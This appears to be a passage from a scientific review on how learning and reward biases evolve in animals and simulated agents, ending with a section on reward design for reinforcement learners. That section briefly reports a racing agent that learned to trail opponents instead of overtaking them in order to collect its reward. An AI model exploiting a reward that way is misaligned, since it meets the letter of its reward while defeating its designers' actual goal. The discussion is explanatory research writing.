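| Early life is a good guide to later life | Inherit the response, if learning is costly | Learn |
| Early life is a poor guide to later life | Inherit the response | Nothing to learn, so do what works best on average |

Learning does seem to trade off against other useful traits. Fruit flies bred for delayed ageing, or for tolerance of poor food as larvae, became worse at learning. *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016) adds that predictions should also account for opportunity costs, meaning what an animal gives up to learn. The bird choosing between bark and soil, for example, lost 0.03 per trial because it kept trying the worse option.

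Some theorists doubt that conditions have to change between generations for learning to evolve. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, model an animal whose memory has a limited number of slots. Each slot holds either an inborn response to one situation or a learned response that the animal can later forget and replace. Suppose there are 100 possible situations and ten slots, and that an inborn response earns 1, a learned one 0.9 and a guess 0.5. An animal with ten inborn responses has one for a tenth of the situations it meets, and averages 0.55. If only five situations recur at any one time, an animal that uses all its slots for learning averages about 0.9, leaving aside the moments when the set of five changes. With only ten possible situations, inborn responses would cover them all and earn 1. Learning evolves in this model because there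 are too many responses to inherit, even though the best response to each situation never changes.

### Ancestry against experience

In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a thesis supervised by Stephens, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) compared the fixity of the best action with the reliability of experience. Fixity is how consistently the same action is best from one generation to the next. Reliability is how often an animal's own experience points to the right action.

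If digging is the best action in 90 per cent of generations and a bird's experience is right 70 per cent of the time, a bird that always digs chooses correctly more often than one that always follows its experience, so selection favours the inherited preference for digging. If the two percentages are swapped, selection favours learning.

The comparison also shows that, with the original numbers, a bird should follow its inherited preference when its own experience contradicts it. Among 1,000 birds spread over many generations, digging is right for 900, but experience misleads 270 of these. Digging is wrong for the other 100, and 70 of them have experience that correctly favours the alternative. The inherited preference is therefore right for 270 of the 340 birds whose experience contradicts it.

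But a bird usually has more than one experience. If each is independently right 70 per cent of the time, digging still has a 62 per cent chance of being right after two experiences in a row against it. After three, the chance falls to 41 per cent and the bird should switch. A starting-value bias can make the bird keep digging after two such experiences and switch after three.

But the errors may not be independent. For example, 30 per cent of young birds might grow up in a dry summer, when pecking works better, even though digging keeps them alive in winter. A hundred failed digs in a dry summer are no more informative than one, because the same drought caused them all. The chance that digging is right stays at 79 per cent however many times the bird fails at it, so the bird should never switch. High fixity therefore justifies ignoring any amount of experience only when that experience is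 misleading in the same way each time.

Inherited preferences also carry a risk that averages can obscure. When an inherited action is wrong, it is wrong for every animal that inherited it, and their losses multiply over the generations. Suppose the right choice leaves two offspring and the wrong one 0.5. At 90 per cent fixity, animals with the inherited preference multiply by about 1.74 per generation over the long run. Learners whose experience is right 70 per cent of the time multiply by 1.55, provided that they make their mistakes independently of one another. If the wrong choice leaves only 0.04 offspring, the rates are 1.35 for animals with the inherited preference and 1.41 for learners. Learners lose the protection of independent mistakes if a single event, such as a drought, misleads all of them at once.

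### Selection experiments on fruit flies

These ideas are difficult to test by comparing species, because nobody knows how reliable experience was for a species' ancestors. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, raise this problem and add that theorists use "change" to mean different things. Fruit flies breed quickly enough that experimenters can create the evolutionary history themselves.

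Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, had already shown that learning responds to selection. They added quinine, which flies avoid, to one of the materials the flies could lay eggs on. Selection favoured flies that still avoided this material several hours later, when the quinine was gone. After 51 generations, the flies learned faster and remembered better.

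Over 30 generations of flies, Dunlap-Lehtilä then varied how fixed the best action was and how reliable experience was. As the theory predicts, whether the flies evolved to learn depended on the combination of the two rather than on either one alone.

Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, tested whether selection could change what flies learn about. They paired quinine with colours or odours and varied how reliable each kind of cue was. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable odours learned better about odours than colours, and populations with reliable colours showed the opposite pattern. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know without being taught, connects this result with older work showing that rats associate tastes with sickness, and sights and sounds with electric shocks, more easily than the other way round.

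A Q-learner could produce this effect by using a separate learning rate for each kind of cue. With a rate of 0.1 for odours and 0.02 for colours, five experiences would close 41 per cent of the gap between an odour's estimated value and its true value, but only 10 per cent for a colour. A short-lived animal might hardly adjust its response to colours, even if its rewards were accurate.

The experiments are direct evidence that selection can shift the balance between inherited preference and experience within a few dozen generations. They provide less evidence about reward biases because, in the experiments with quinine, the flies' aversion to it supplied the reward signal, and the flies evolved changes in how they learned from that signal.

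### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also affect which behaviours become innate, an idea known as the Baldwin effect. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive long enough to reproduce, and selection can then favour those that need less learning to acquire it. Over many generations, the behaviour may become innate.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the best-known demonstration in 1987. Their simulated organisms had 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million possible combinations was useful. An organism with 19 correct switches did no better than one with none, so evolution alone depended largely on chance to produce the right combination.

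Hinton and Nowlan therefore allowed genes to leave switches open. At the start, a quarter of the genes set their switch correctly, a quarter set it wrongly and half left it open. Each organism then had up to 1,000 trials to guess the settings of its open switches at random, and it stopped when it found the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the higher its fitness, from 1 for an organism that never succeeded to 20 for one born with every switch set correctly.

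In a starting population of 1,000, about three organisms have no wrong switches. These few have a chance of guessing the rest, and they leave more offspring if they do. The next table gives the average fitness, calculated from these rules, of an organism whose other switches are all correct:

| Switches left open | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

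Learning turns an isolated fitness peak into a slope that selection can climb, but the slope flattens near the top. Going from ten open switches to five multiplies fitness by about 2.5, while fixing the last five adds only 3 per cent. An organism with five open switches needs on average about 32 of its 1,000 trials to find the answer, and from then on it behaves exactly like an organism born with the answer. Selection therefore favours fixing the remaining switches only very weakly, and many stayed open in the simulation.

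How far the process goes depends on how much learning reduces fitness. If each wrong guess had carried a risk of death, the last five switches would have mattered a great deal. When learning reduces fitness only slightly, part of a behaviour may still have to be learned in every generation, even in a perfectly stable environment.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, used four selection regimes to study how learning affected the evolution of flies' innate preferences for places to lay eggs. The opportunity to learn sped up the evolution of an innate preference in some circumstances and slowed it in others, so the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour becomes innate, is not a general rule.

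Inborn behaviour can hide differences too. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, organisms with an inborn skill at evading carnivores no longer needed to learn it. Ackley and Littman suggested that the skill kept selection from acting on the poorly adapted part of the organism that guided learning. An animal could therefore have a badly mistaken reward for an action without being harmed by it, as long as learning never had a chance to change its behaviour.

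### Inheriting a goal instead of an action

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the solution itself becomes inborn. *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, compared inheriting a solution with inheriting a reward. The simulated agents had one or two internal drives, such as energy, each with ten levels. A drive decayed over time, and each action raised it, lowered it or left it alone. Fitness depended on bringing every drive to its highest level and keeping it there.

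Some agents inherited a complete table of action values and did not learn. The others inherited a reward function and learned the action values through Q-learning. Damoulas and colleagues describe the inherited reward as independent of particular behaviours because it scores changes in the agent's internal state. In one version, however, the neural network that calculated the reward also received the action as an input, so the reward was not fully independent of behaviour.

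Both methods produced perfect agents with one drive and a stable environment, though the learners reached high fitness in fewer generations. With two drives and a test that required the best action every time, evolution without learning had not produced a perfect agent after 50,000 generations.

The difference was larger when the environment changed. In the most extreme case, the effects of the actions reversed every generation, so an action that had raised a drive now lowered it. Agents that inherited action values did badly, and their fitness fluctuated. Even when the reversals came only every 600 generations, their fitness dropped suddenly at each one. After some early fluctuations, populations that combined inherited rewards with learning produced perfect agents generation after generation. The reward function could store the fact that a full drive was good, which stayed true even when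 the actions that raised the drive changed.

However, the learners had at least 10,000 cycles of practice before the test, and mistakes during practice did not reduce their fitness. If they had, inherited action values would have looked better in the stable environment. The experiment also left out agents that inherit action values and then correct them by learning, which is how a starting-value bias works. Damoulas and colleagues correctly argue that such agents would be at a disadvantage because they must unlearn old habits after each reversal, but the disadvantage may be small when learning is fast.

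### When an inherited reward goes out of date

A reward can also become obsolete. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population of foraging agents that received a reward of 0.3 for each coin they picked up, 0.3 per unit of food and 1 for each offspring. The coins were useless, but while they were scarce, collecting them took little time. Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins.

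In an earlier test with fixed behaviour, populations survived when up to 30 coins fell every ten seconds. At 50 or more they always collapsed, because the agents collected coins instead of eating and reproducing. In the main experiment, the supply passed 50 coins every ten seconds after about 14 maximum lifespans in one condition and about 21 in another. No population with fixed rewards survived. Those that learned continuously lasted longer, about 7,900 seconds on average instead of about 5,000 when the supply rose faster, but their agents were still learning to satisfy a reward that valued coins as highly as before.

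Other populations could change their rewards. When an agent became a mother, she compared the reward she had accumulated from each source with an inherited expectation for her age. If she had gained less from coins than expected, she passed on a smaller reward for coins and a lower expectation, and if she had gained more, she passed on a larger reward and a higher expectation. This rule tended to make offspring behave like their mothers, whether or not the mothers' behaviour was wise. The rule worked because agents that spent less time on coins had more offspring.

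With this rule, 83 per cent of populations survived the faster increase and 80 per cent the slower one. The reward for a coin fell to between 0.03 and 0.04 on average, while the reward for food stayed near its original value. Agents still picked up nearby coins, but they no longer passed up food or mating for them. When Bailey made the coins beneficial instead, the reward for collecting them rose to its maximum of 1.

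The populations could adapt only to a limited extent. When coins were mildly poisonous and their supply rose slowly, 75 per cent of populations survived, but when the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster, none did. Bailey attributes the difference to how fast the supply rose, though the strength of the poison also differed. Letting the agents' bodies evolve at the same time also led every population to collapse when the supply of ordinary coins rose faster, but 75 per cent survived when it rose more slowly.

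These results show that an inherited reward can be dangerous when conditions change within a few dozen lifetimes, but they don't show that natural selection would correct the reward as quickly. Ordinary mutation is random, whereas Bailey's mothers adjusted their offspring's rewards in the direction of their own experience. All the agents also shared one learned policy, so newborns did not have to learn from scratch.

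The collapse also does not prove that the original reward for coins was above the override threshold. Dying early brought a penalty of −1, and Bailey notes that agents could have earned more reward under the original function by collecting fewer coins and living longer. The agents did not discover this in time. If the population dies out before learning can overcome a bias, that bias may be as harmful as a permanent one.

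### Is stability enough?

Suppose the bird's payoffs are now 1.0 for digging and 0.4 for pecking, and that they occasionally swap for a whole generation. In an ordinary generation, a bird with accurate starting estimates digs from the first trial, so adding a reward bias of 0.8 towards digging does not help it. In a generation when the payoffs are swapped, the bird without this bias takes about 30 trials to switch to pecking. The biased bird never switches, and ends up about 520 worse off over 1,000 trials.

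To do as well on average as a good starting estimate, the reward bias would have to bring some other benefit in ordinary generations. This benefit must be at least 58 per lifetime if the payoffs swap in one generation out of ten, about 5 if they swap in one out of a hundred, and about 0.5 if they swap in one out of a thousand. Stability reduces the disadvantage of a strong bias, but it doesn't make selection favour the bias over a good starting estimate. If the payoffs never swap, selection favours neither.

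The extra benefit has to come from cases where experience would otherwise teach the animal the wrong behaviour. In the dry-summer example, a bird with an accurate starting estimate learns to peck and enters the winter with the wrong habit. A reward bias above the threshold keeps the bird digging. A very low learning rate or a reflex would also keep it digging, so animals that persist in acts that bring them nothing could have any of these three mechanisms.

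A stable link between an outcome and fitness favours an inherited reward for that outcome, because a high starting estimate lasts only if later reward supports it. The bird's reward has so far included the fitness benefit, but no animal directly perceives how much a meal adds to its expected number of offspring. If sweetness were not rewarding in itself, and nothing the animal could feel followed from it, a high starting estimate for sweet food would fall with every bite, however nourishing the food. If the link between the outcome and fitness breaks, the inherited reward becomes a liability, since the animal's own experience may contain little to correct it.

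## Testing which explanation holds

A bird that keeps digging even when this leaves it worse off behaves the same way whether its ancestors gained by discouraging rivals, by making up for a short memory, or not at all. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something that matters to only one of them. The explanations differ on whether the bias needs partners who learn, whether it lies in the reward or elsewhere in the learner, and whether selection favoured it or merely failed to remove it.

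### Do the partners have to learn?

In a simulation, an experimenter can stop the partners from learning while the population keeps evolving. In the hawk–dove game, a stubborn extra hawk would then keep losing because its rivals never learn to yield, so selection should remove the bias. A solitary forager's liking for novelty should be unaffected.

A thief that stops learning before it meets a punisher will keep stealing, so the punisher's losses bring no benefit. If the thief stops learning only after that meeting, it will keep away, and the victim's bias will do no harm, so selection will have little effect on the bias. For a fair test, each new generation needs partners that have never learned.

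The next table gives the predictions for a population that evolves for many generations after the change.

| Explanation | Partners stop learning | The learner sees further ahead | The environment becomes more variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on partners | Bias declines | Bias declines, unless partners respond to the reward itself | Bias declines if partners change too often to learn |
| The learner's limits | No change | Bias declines | Biases towards particular actions decline, but general ones, such as a liking for novelty, may persist |
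| Stored knowledge | No change | Little change, unless the animal can also discover what it would have inherited | Bias declines if conditions change between generations, but may grow if early experience becomes misleading |
| Weak selection | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent change, unless the bias starts to do more harm |

Testing learners with more foresight is not enough to distinguish the social explanation from the one based on the learner's limits, because both predict that the bias will decline. In the investment game, for example, the bias depended on both short-sighted learning and partners who adjusted. Experimenters also need several populations for each test, because under weak selection a single population could drift in the predicted direction by chance.

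These predictions are about how a bias evolves, so watching one animal with an unteachable thief does not test them. A victim that inherited its bias from ancestors who met teachable thieves will punish an unteachable one too.

### Persistence without a biased reward

An animal can also persist in a poor choice even when its rewards equal its payoffs. Choice hysteresis is a tendency to repeat choices more often than their results justify. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) compared two possible sources of this tendency, neither of which changes the reward.

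One source of bias is a difference between two learning rates. The agent updates its estimate at rate α₊ after a better-than-expected result and at rate α₋ after a worse-than-expected one. If α₊ is larger, a positive surprise changes the estimate more than a negative surprise of the same size.

The other source is a plain tendency to repeat. For each option, the agent keeps a trace C that rises towards 1 whenever it chooses the option and fades towards 0 whenever it doesn't. The probability of choosing option A over option B is:

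P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(C_A − C_B)])

Here β sets how strongly the estimates guide the choice, and φ sets how strongly past choices do. An agent tends to repeat its past choices when φ is positive and to alternate when φ is negative.

Each simulated population had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 160 choices between two options that gave either +1 or −1. In every generation, the 50 agents that had chosen the better option least often left no offspring, and the 50 that had chosen it most often left two each. Hoxha and colleagues ran each simulation for 200 generations and repeated it 100 times. In the standard environment, one option gave +1 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and the agents faced a new pair of options after every 20 choices. The table shows how often each tendency evolved when the agents' starting traits were random.

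| Environment | Runs favouring good news | Runs favouring repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (25% and 75%) | 100% | 36–52% |
| Easy (5% and 95%) | 100% | 84% |
| Hard (45% and 55%) | 100% | 0% |
| Poor (5% and 55%) | 100% | 52% |
| Rich (45% and 95%) | 36% | 80% |
| New options every 5 choices | 100% | 36% |
| New options every 80 choices | 100% | 100% |
| Options swap values once | 84–100% | 0% |
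| Options swap values 7 times | 52–96% | 0% |
| Options swap values 31 times | 0% | 0% |

The learning-rate asymmetry evolved far more reliably than the tendency to repeat. The asymmetry reversed when the options swapped values often, presumably because a bad result was then a useful sign that they had just swapped. Repeating helped mainly when the agents had a long time to benefit from a choice that was probably right.

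Hoxha and colleagues suggest that learning more from good news than bad helps by widening the gap between the two estimates, so that chance results are less likely to mislead the agent. A calculation from their learning rule supports this for the poor environment, where the average gap grows from 1.0 to 1.3 if α₊ is three times α₋ and the agent samples both options often. But in the standard environment, the same asymmetry narrows the gap from 1.0 to 0.8. The benefit there must come from something else, perhaps from ignoring an occasional bad result after settling on the better option.

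### How a learning rate can imitate a liking

Favouring good news can also lead to a permanent mistake. Suppose pecking always brings 1.0, while digging brings 2 on a fifth of trials and nothing on the rest. Digging still averages 0.4. If the bird's learning rate is 0.1 for good news and 0.01 for bad news, its estimate for digging settles around:

(2 × 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 1.43

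Although its rewards are accurate, the bird therefore comes to prefer digging and loses an average of 0.6 per trial, as it would with a reward bias of 0.8.

Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, let the two learning rates evolve in agents that chose between a risky option and a safer one. Both options' payoffs varied, but the risky option's varied more. In one set of simulations, 10,000 agents made 500 choices per generation for 5,000 generations. When the safer option was better on average, the agents evolved to learn more from bad news than from good. When the risky option was better, they evolved to learn more from good news, except in three of 35 tasks.

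Bad news matters so much because a few poor early results can make the agent stop choosing the risky option, and it then cannot correct its estimate. A low learning rate for bad news makes this less likely.

In another set of simulations, each agent faced four different tasks in its life, with the same learning rates for all of them. Before these rates evolved, agents chose the safer option about 38 per cent of the time in tasks where the risky one was better. If at least one of the four tasks favoured risk, the agents typically evolved to learn more from good news. Populations that evolved with both kinds of task generally chose well in both.

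Homma and Takezawa then gave the evolved agents pairs of options with equal average payoffs. When the averages were positive, the largest group of agents almost always chose the safer option, and the next largest almost always chose the risky one. When the averages were negative, more agents took risks. The agents' rewards were simply their payoffs, though an observer could conclude from their choices that some liked safety and others liked danger.

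Hoxha and colleagues' results raise the possibility that an apparent learning-rate asymmetry is actually a tendency to repeat choices. Homma and Takezawa checked this by giving their agents an inherited tendency to repeat choices, and the asymmetry still evolved. But agents with a single learning rate performed about as well as those with two, so performance on these tasks does not explain why an animal would need separate rates.

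### Experiments that separate the sources

Unless an estimate starts too high, no pair of learning rates can raise it above the best result the action has ever brought, but a reward bias can. An experimenter could therefore test between the two explanations by making digging bring exactly 0.4 every time. The bird that learns faster from better-than-expected results would start pecking after 54 digs, because every dig would now bring less than it expected. A bird with a reward bias of 0.8 would keep digging.

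A tendency to repeat depends on the bird's history. Once a bird has dug for long enough, its traces make digging the more likely choice if φ is greater than 0.6β, even though pecking is worth 0.6 more. An otherwise identical bird that had spent its early life pecking would keep pecking. Raising some birds where only digging is possible and others where only pecking is possible would distinguish this tendency from a reward bias. A strong reward bias should eventually lead both groups to dig, provided they explore, whereas strong traces should keep each group doing whatever it did first.

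Long exposure to reversed payoffs can distinguish a reward bias from a starting-value bias, but the exposure needed depends on how fast the animal learns. At a learning rate of 0.001, the over-optimistic bird would need 288 digs before it started pecking, and an experimenter who stopped after 200 would mistake slow learning for rigid behaviour. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter could measure how quickly the same animal learns about an action for which it has no apparent bias. The comparison should use the same kind of cue, since fruit flies evolved to learn better about some kinds of cue than others.

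The direction of change is also informative, because a starting-value bias does less harm with practice, while a reward bias can do more.

In a simulation, the experimenter can delete the bias from the reward. The bird that has learned to value digging at 1.2 then gives it up after three digs, while a bird with a digging reflex keeps digging. An experimenter can't edit a real animal's reward function but can take away the food. If neither digging nor pecking brings any food, a bird that likes digging itself should still prefer to dig. A bird that overvalues the food found by digging should lose its preference, because its bias multiplies a payoff that is now zero.

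Moving an animal to a new partner tests whether it has only learned how one individual responds. A victim with an inherited liking for punishing should punish the stranger too, while one that punishes only because it worked on a particular thief has no reason to. However, an animal may also generalise what it learned from one partner to the next, so the best subjects would have no previous experience of theft. Adults like those in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment cannot meet this condition.

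### Animals that drift away from their training

Keller and Marian Breland were psychologists who trained animals commercially for exhibits and advertisements. By 1961, they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species with food rewards. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases in which this training broke down.

In one case, pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and drop them in, usually four or five for each portion of food. They learned quickly and worked eagerly at first. Over weeks or months they slowed, because they kept dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig could take about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

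A raccoon learned to pick up a coin but was reluctant to let go of it over the box. When the task required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing increased over time, although it brought no food. In another task, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide. At least a fifth of them began dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor instead, and some did this with more than half of the capsules.

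Breland and Breland called this "instinctive drift", because the animals drifted towards their species' normal ways of getting food. Pigs root in the ground, raccoons rub and wash prey such as crayfish, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. The intrusive behaviour took more effort than the trained behaviour and delayed the food.

The deterioration with practice is hard to explain by a starting-value bias, which should have caused the most trouble at the beginning. We would expect it if rooting were rewarding in itself, but also if the coin became a signal for food and began to trigger the behaviour that food triggers. The signal explanation fits the delay because the pig must first learn that coins lead to food, and it might also explain why hunger made the problem worse.

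These were also reports from working trainers, not controlled experiments. Breland and Breland chose their examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures and gave few figures for how common each problem was. A useful follow-up would train thirsty pigs to carry coins for water. The pigs should still root with the coins if they simply like rooting, but should do so less if they had been treating coins as food because coins predicted food.

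### Pigeons that peck away their food

A better-controlled example began with the finding that pigeons will peck a light that signals food, even if pecking has no effect. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins repeatedly lit a small disc, called a key, just before giving pigeons grain. Of 70 birds, 68 pecked the key at least once within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Far fewer would probably have pecked if the light and the food had been unrelated, and birds in the control groups did not reliably peck.

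In 1969, Williams and Williams lit a key for six seconds on each trial and then gave the bird grain unless it had pecked the lit key. Ten birds trained under this rule from the start. All ten began to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds had first learned to peck when pecking brought food. Under the new rule, they pecked only slightly less and continued for more than 1,000 trials.

This is strong evidence of override, because a peck always lost the bird that trial's food and learning did not stop the pecking. It also makes an inherited high estimate for pecking an unlikely cause, since the ten birds started pecking only after training began. Learning more from good news than from bad could not have raised their estimate for pecking above their estimate for waiting, because a peck never brought food.

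The pigeons may have had a reward bias towards pecking, but their behaviour can be explained without one. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, reproduced it in a model that rewards only eating. The model combines two learning systems. One learns the consequences of each action and favours waiting near the food. The other learns the value of objects, including the lit key, and draws the bird towards the valuable ones regardless of the consequences. The bird's choice depends on a weighted sum of the two systems' outputs.

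A simplified calculation shows how a valued signal can keep the bird pecking. Suppose food is worth 1, a peck cancels the food, the light's value v tracks the share of trials on which food follows it, and the probability of a peck equals v. If v is 0.8, the bird pecks on 80 per cent of trials and gets food on only 20 per cent, so the light loses value. If v is 0.2, the bird gets food on 80 per cent of trials, so the light gains value. The value settles at 0.5, where the bird keeps losing half its food indefinitely even though it never finds pecking rewarding.

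*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) gives some support to this kind of explanation. In the experiment, one key colour signalled food and another signalled an electric shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was due. The pigeons pecked on food trials and lost the food, but did not peck on shock trials, when pecking would have spared them the shock. They therefore had no general liking for pecking lit keys, but they may still have had a narrower reward bias towards pecking at signals for food.

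A further experiment by Williams and Williams leaves the same uncertainty. Birds that could not stop pecking one key would move to another if pecking it did not lose them food. A bird that likes pecking would switch to get both the food and the pleasure of pecking. But in Lesaint and colleagues' model, the harmless key can attract the bird even if it does not like pecking.

Researchers disagree about whether birds keep pecking when pecking cancels the food. Sanabria and colleagues reported in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006) that cancelling the food reduced pecking to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute, close to the rate without training. In their procedure, the light stayed on for a fixed period even if the bird pecked, whereas in the 1969 experiment a peck turned it off. Lesaint and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to differences between individual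 birds, and their model could reproduce both results when they changed the weight of each learning system. But they adjusted the model's settings by hand to match the results, so this shows only that their explanation is possible.

These experiments do not show why the behaviour evolved. No partner was learning from the pigeon's pecks, so a current social effect cannot explain why the pigeon keeps pecking. In the wild, pecking at something that signals food probably gets the bird the food far more often than it drives the food away. The tendency could therefore store useful knowledge, or it could save the bird from working out the consequences of every peck. Experimenters have to compare populations over generations to decide between these explanations.

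### Favoured by selection, or only tolerated?

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population in which some rewards evolved much more consistently than others. Their agents moved around a walled area, found food and gained energy by eating it. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each inherited two weights, one for food and one for movement, and learned from the reward:

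reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × strength of movement

The weights began close to zero, and each birth added a random mutation. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, with a typical population of 130 to 150.

In all five runs the reward for food became positive, and in most agents its weight exceeded 4. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in two. A negative reward makes sense because moving less saves energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive reward may help newborn agents explore before they have found any food, though it may become a disadvantage later.

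The large positive weights could also be due to chance. Mutations came from a distribution that occasionally produces very large changes. Without selection or the limits of −10 and 10 on each weight, half of all lineages would end up more than 7 from their starting point after 350 generations. So the size of a weight is poor evidence of selection, and agreement between runs is more informative. Five positive results out of five would happen by chance only once in 32 times, while a three-to-two split would be consistent with chance. The thousands of agents in a run add little to this evidence because they share recent ancestors.

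But the runs could also have split under strong selection. Moving at full power used more than twice as much energy as staying alive, and when Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy needed for movement, all ten test populations died out. There could be two good solutions, one for agents that save energy and another for agents that explore. Kanagawa and Doya could have tested this by starting new populations with movement weights between the two outcomes. If those agents did worse than both existing types, selection would be keeping the types apart. If they did equally well, chance would be the better explanation. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs, so selection probably acts on it in some environments.

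Rewards for less important foods varied even more. One food gave only a fifth of the normal energy, and its reward ranged from negative to positive. Another was poisonous, yet its reward was positive in most runs. Kanagawa and Doya give the energy lost by eating it as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another, compared with a gain of 1 from normal food. There could be up to three times as much normal food as poison, and if agents ate the two in that proportion, the poison would reduce the energy they gained by 13 to 20 per cent. Selection should act against a loss that large, so either the agents mostly avoided the poison despite its positive reward, or mutation changed the weights faster than selection could correct them.

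Weak selection is a more natural explanation for what happened when food was plentiful. In a smaller area with the same supply of food, agents ate about 4.5 times as much per step. Their reward for food became only slightly positive, and their reward for movement showed no clear trend. If almost any reward function leads an agent to enough food, selection barely favours one over another. However, these agents also lived much longer, so ten million steps covered fewer generations, which may be part of the reason their weights stayed small.

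### When the fitness curve is nearly flat

Selection can shape a bias only if the size of the bias affects how many offspring an animal has. In a population of N animals that reproduce asexually, chance usually outweighs selection when a trait changes reproductive success by less than about 1/N. For a population of 140, that is about 0.7 per cent.

Suppose a bias lowers a bird's payoff by 0.6 each time a certain choice arises, and the bird's lifetime payoff is otherwise 1,000. If reproduction is proportional to payoff, selection would barely act against this bias in a population of 140 unless the choice arose more than about 12 times in a lifetime. In a population of 10,000, once in every six lifetimes would be enough. A strong bias can therefore persist by chance if it concerns a rare event or if the population is small, and the strength of the bias is then no evidence of what was useful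 to the animal's ancestors.

One way to detect selection is to start populations with different trait values and see whether they converge, as Hoxha and colleagues did in their standard environment. The preference for good news, an asymmetry in learning rates, evolved in every run from all five starting conditions. The tendency to repeat evolved in every run when all traits started at zero, in 64 per cent of runs when agents started with moderate, equal learning rates, and in none when they already favoured good news. Selection clearly supported the preference for good news, whereas the tendency to repeat depended on the agents' other starting traits.

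Even convergence on a trait doesn't prove that the trait is useful, because offspring in these simulations inherited all of their parent's traits together. A useless tendency to repeat actions could spread because the first agents with a good learning rate happened to have it. Letting offspring combine traits from two parents would separate the useful trait from the useless one.

A more direct method is to compare animals that have a bias with otherwise identical animals that don't, but small differences are very hard to detect this way. If animals average two offspring, with a random variance of two, detecting a 0.7 per cent difference would take about 80,000 animals in each group. Letting the two types compete over many generations is more practical because the advantage compounds. In a large population, an advantage of 0.7 per cent doubles the ratio of animals with the bias to those without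 it in about 100 generations, which is two to three times as long as most of the fruit fly experiments lasted.

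## Choosing a reward that differs from the goal

A person who trains a reinforcement learner has the same role as natural selection in the simulations. The designer picks the reward the learner will learn from and judges the resulting behaviour by a separate standard, such as games won. The reward doesn't have to be a copy of the goal, and on the optimal-reward account a copy is often not the best choice for a limited learner. Unlike natural selection, however, a designer can pick the wrong standard, because in evolution whatever reproduces more is fitter by definition.

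### The case for departing from the goal, and the case against

Sometimes the reward can simply copy the goal. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, points out that the program that mastered the board game Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every other step. Its designers still had to choose a scoring convention, because rule sets for Go disagree in a few rare positions.

A reward based only on winning or losing arrives late and gives the learner little information about which of its many moves mattered. OpenAI's researchers trained agents to play Dota, a team video game, using a weighted sum of signals that experts in the game had selected. An agent they trained on wins and losses alone learned roughly ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway.

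Sony's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo shows the risk. The agent was rewarded for progress around the track and penalized for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction. It learned to follow fast opponents instead of overtaking them, because following brought plenty of reward without the danger of a crash. Sony's researchers had to add a reward for passing other cars, which they realized only by watching the agent drive.

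A reward that suits one learner may also be wrong for a better one. For example, Sorg's best reward for a life of 20,000 steps would have kept a longer-lived agent away from its best food. A more capable learner needs less help and is more likely to find any unintended behaviour the reward happens to favour, so departing from the goal becomes less useful and potentially more harmful as learners improve.

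### Bonuses that cancel out

The shaping rewards mentioned earlier leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for bonuses that depend on a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state. It can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

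F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's discount factor. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison of bonuses for walking robots, contrasts this with a direct bonus. A direct bonus pays the agent for being in a good state, and a potential-based bonus pays it for reaching a better one. The agent has to give the bonus back if it returns.

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted bonuses add up to

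[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. As the path gets longer, the power of γ in front of the last potential shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on where the agent started, so every behaviour available from that state gains or loses the same amount, and the best behaviour does not change.

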